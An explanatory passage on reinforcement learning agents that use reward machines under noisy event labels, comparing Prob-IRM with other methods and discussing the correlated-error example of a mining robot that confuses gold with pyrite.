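The agents had to learn the reward machine as well as the policy, and in the main experiments only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. An older method that treats every label as correct solved all three office tasks without noise. With noise, it did much worse and no longer converged on the longest task, visiting four locations in order. Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, gives less weight to unlikely label sequences, and its policy receives a probability for each machine state instead of a single guess. Prob-IRM solved all three tasks at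 90% confidence. At 80%, it did well on sequences of up to three locations, but its performance began to decline at four and fell drastically at five, because long runs without a labelling error become too rare.

When Parac and colleagues used trained classifiers as sensors, even agents with a correct handwritten reward machine settled on suboptimal policies. In another test, with noise on every sensor, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. False reports of coffee and of the office added up over an episode until the program wrongly marked the task as finished, and this took longer with the learned machine.

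Prob-IRM assumes that the agent has one reliable signal, which always indicates whether an episode ended in success or failure. A patrol that never ends cannot provide this signal.

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a different test, in which agents train with correct labels and face random labelling errors only after training. But real errors are often not independent. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a mining robot that must deliver gold but can't reliably distinguish it from pyrite. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to a cell containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent, its estimated probability of having found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to $1-0.7^k$ after $k$. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either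 every dig in that cell yields gold or none does.

In the experiments, robots that updated their beliefs this way dug at the same cell again and again. Robots that rounded each belief to yes or no often collected pyrite from a cell they rated at 0.6 and went straight to the depot. Both kinds had received correct rewards during training, so the errors affected only how they tracked their own progress. A wrapper that computed rewards from the same beliefs would have rewarded the first kind for digging in the same place.

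Li and colleagues got the best results by predicting the state of the reward machine directly from the robot's whole history. In the three larger environments, they trained a neural network to do this, and agents using it performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. But to train the network, they needed 2,000 episodes per environment with the correct machine states.
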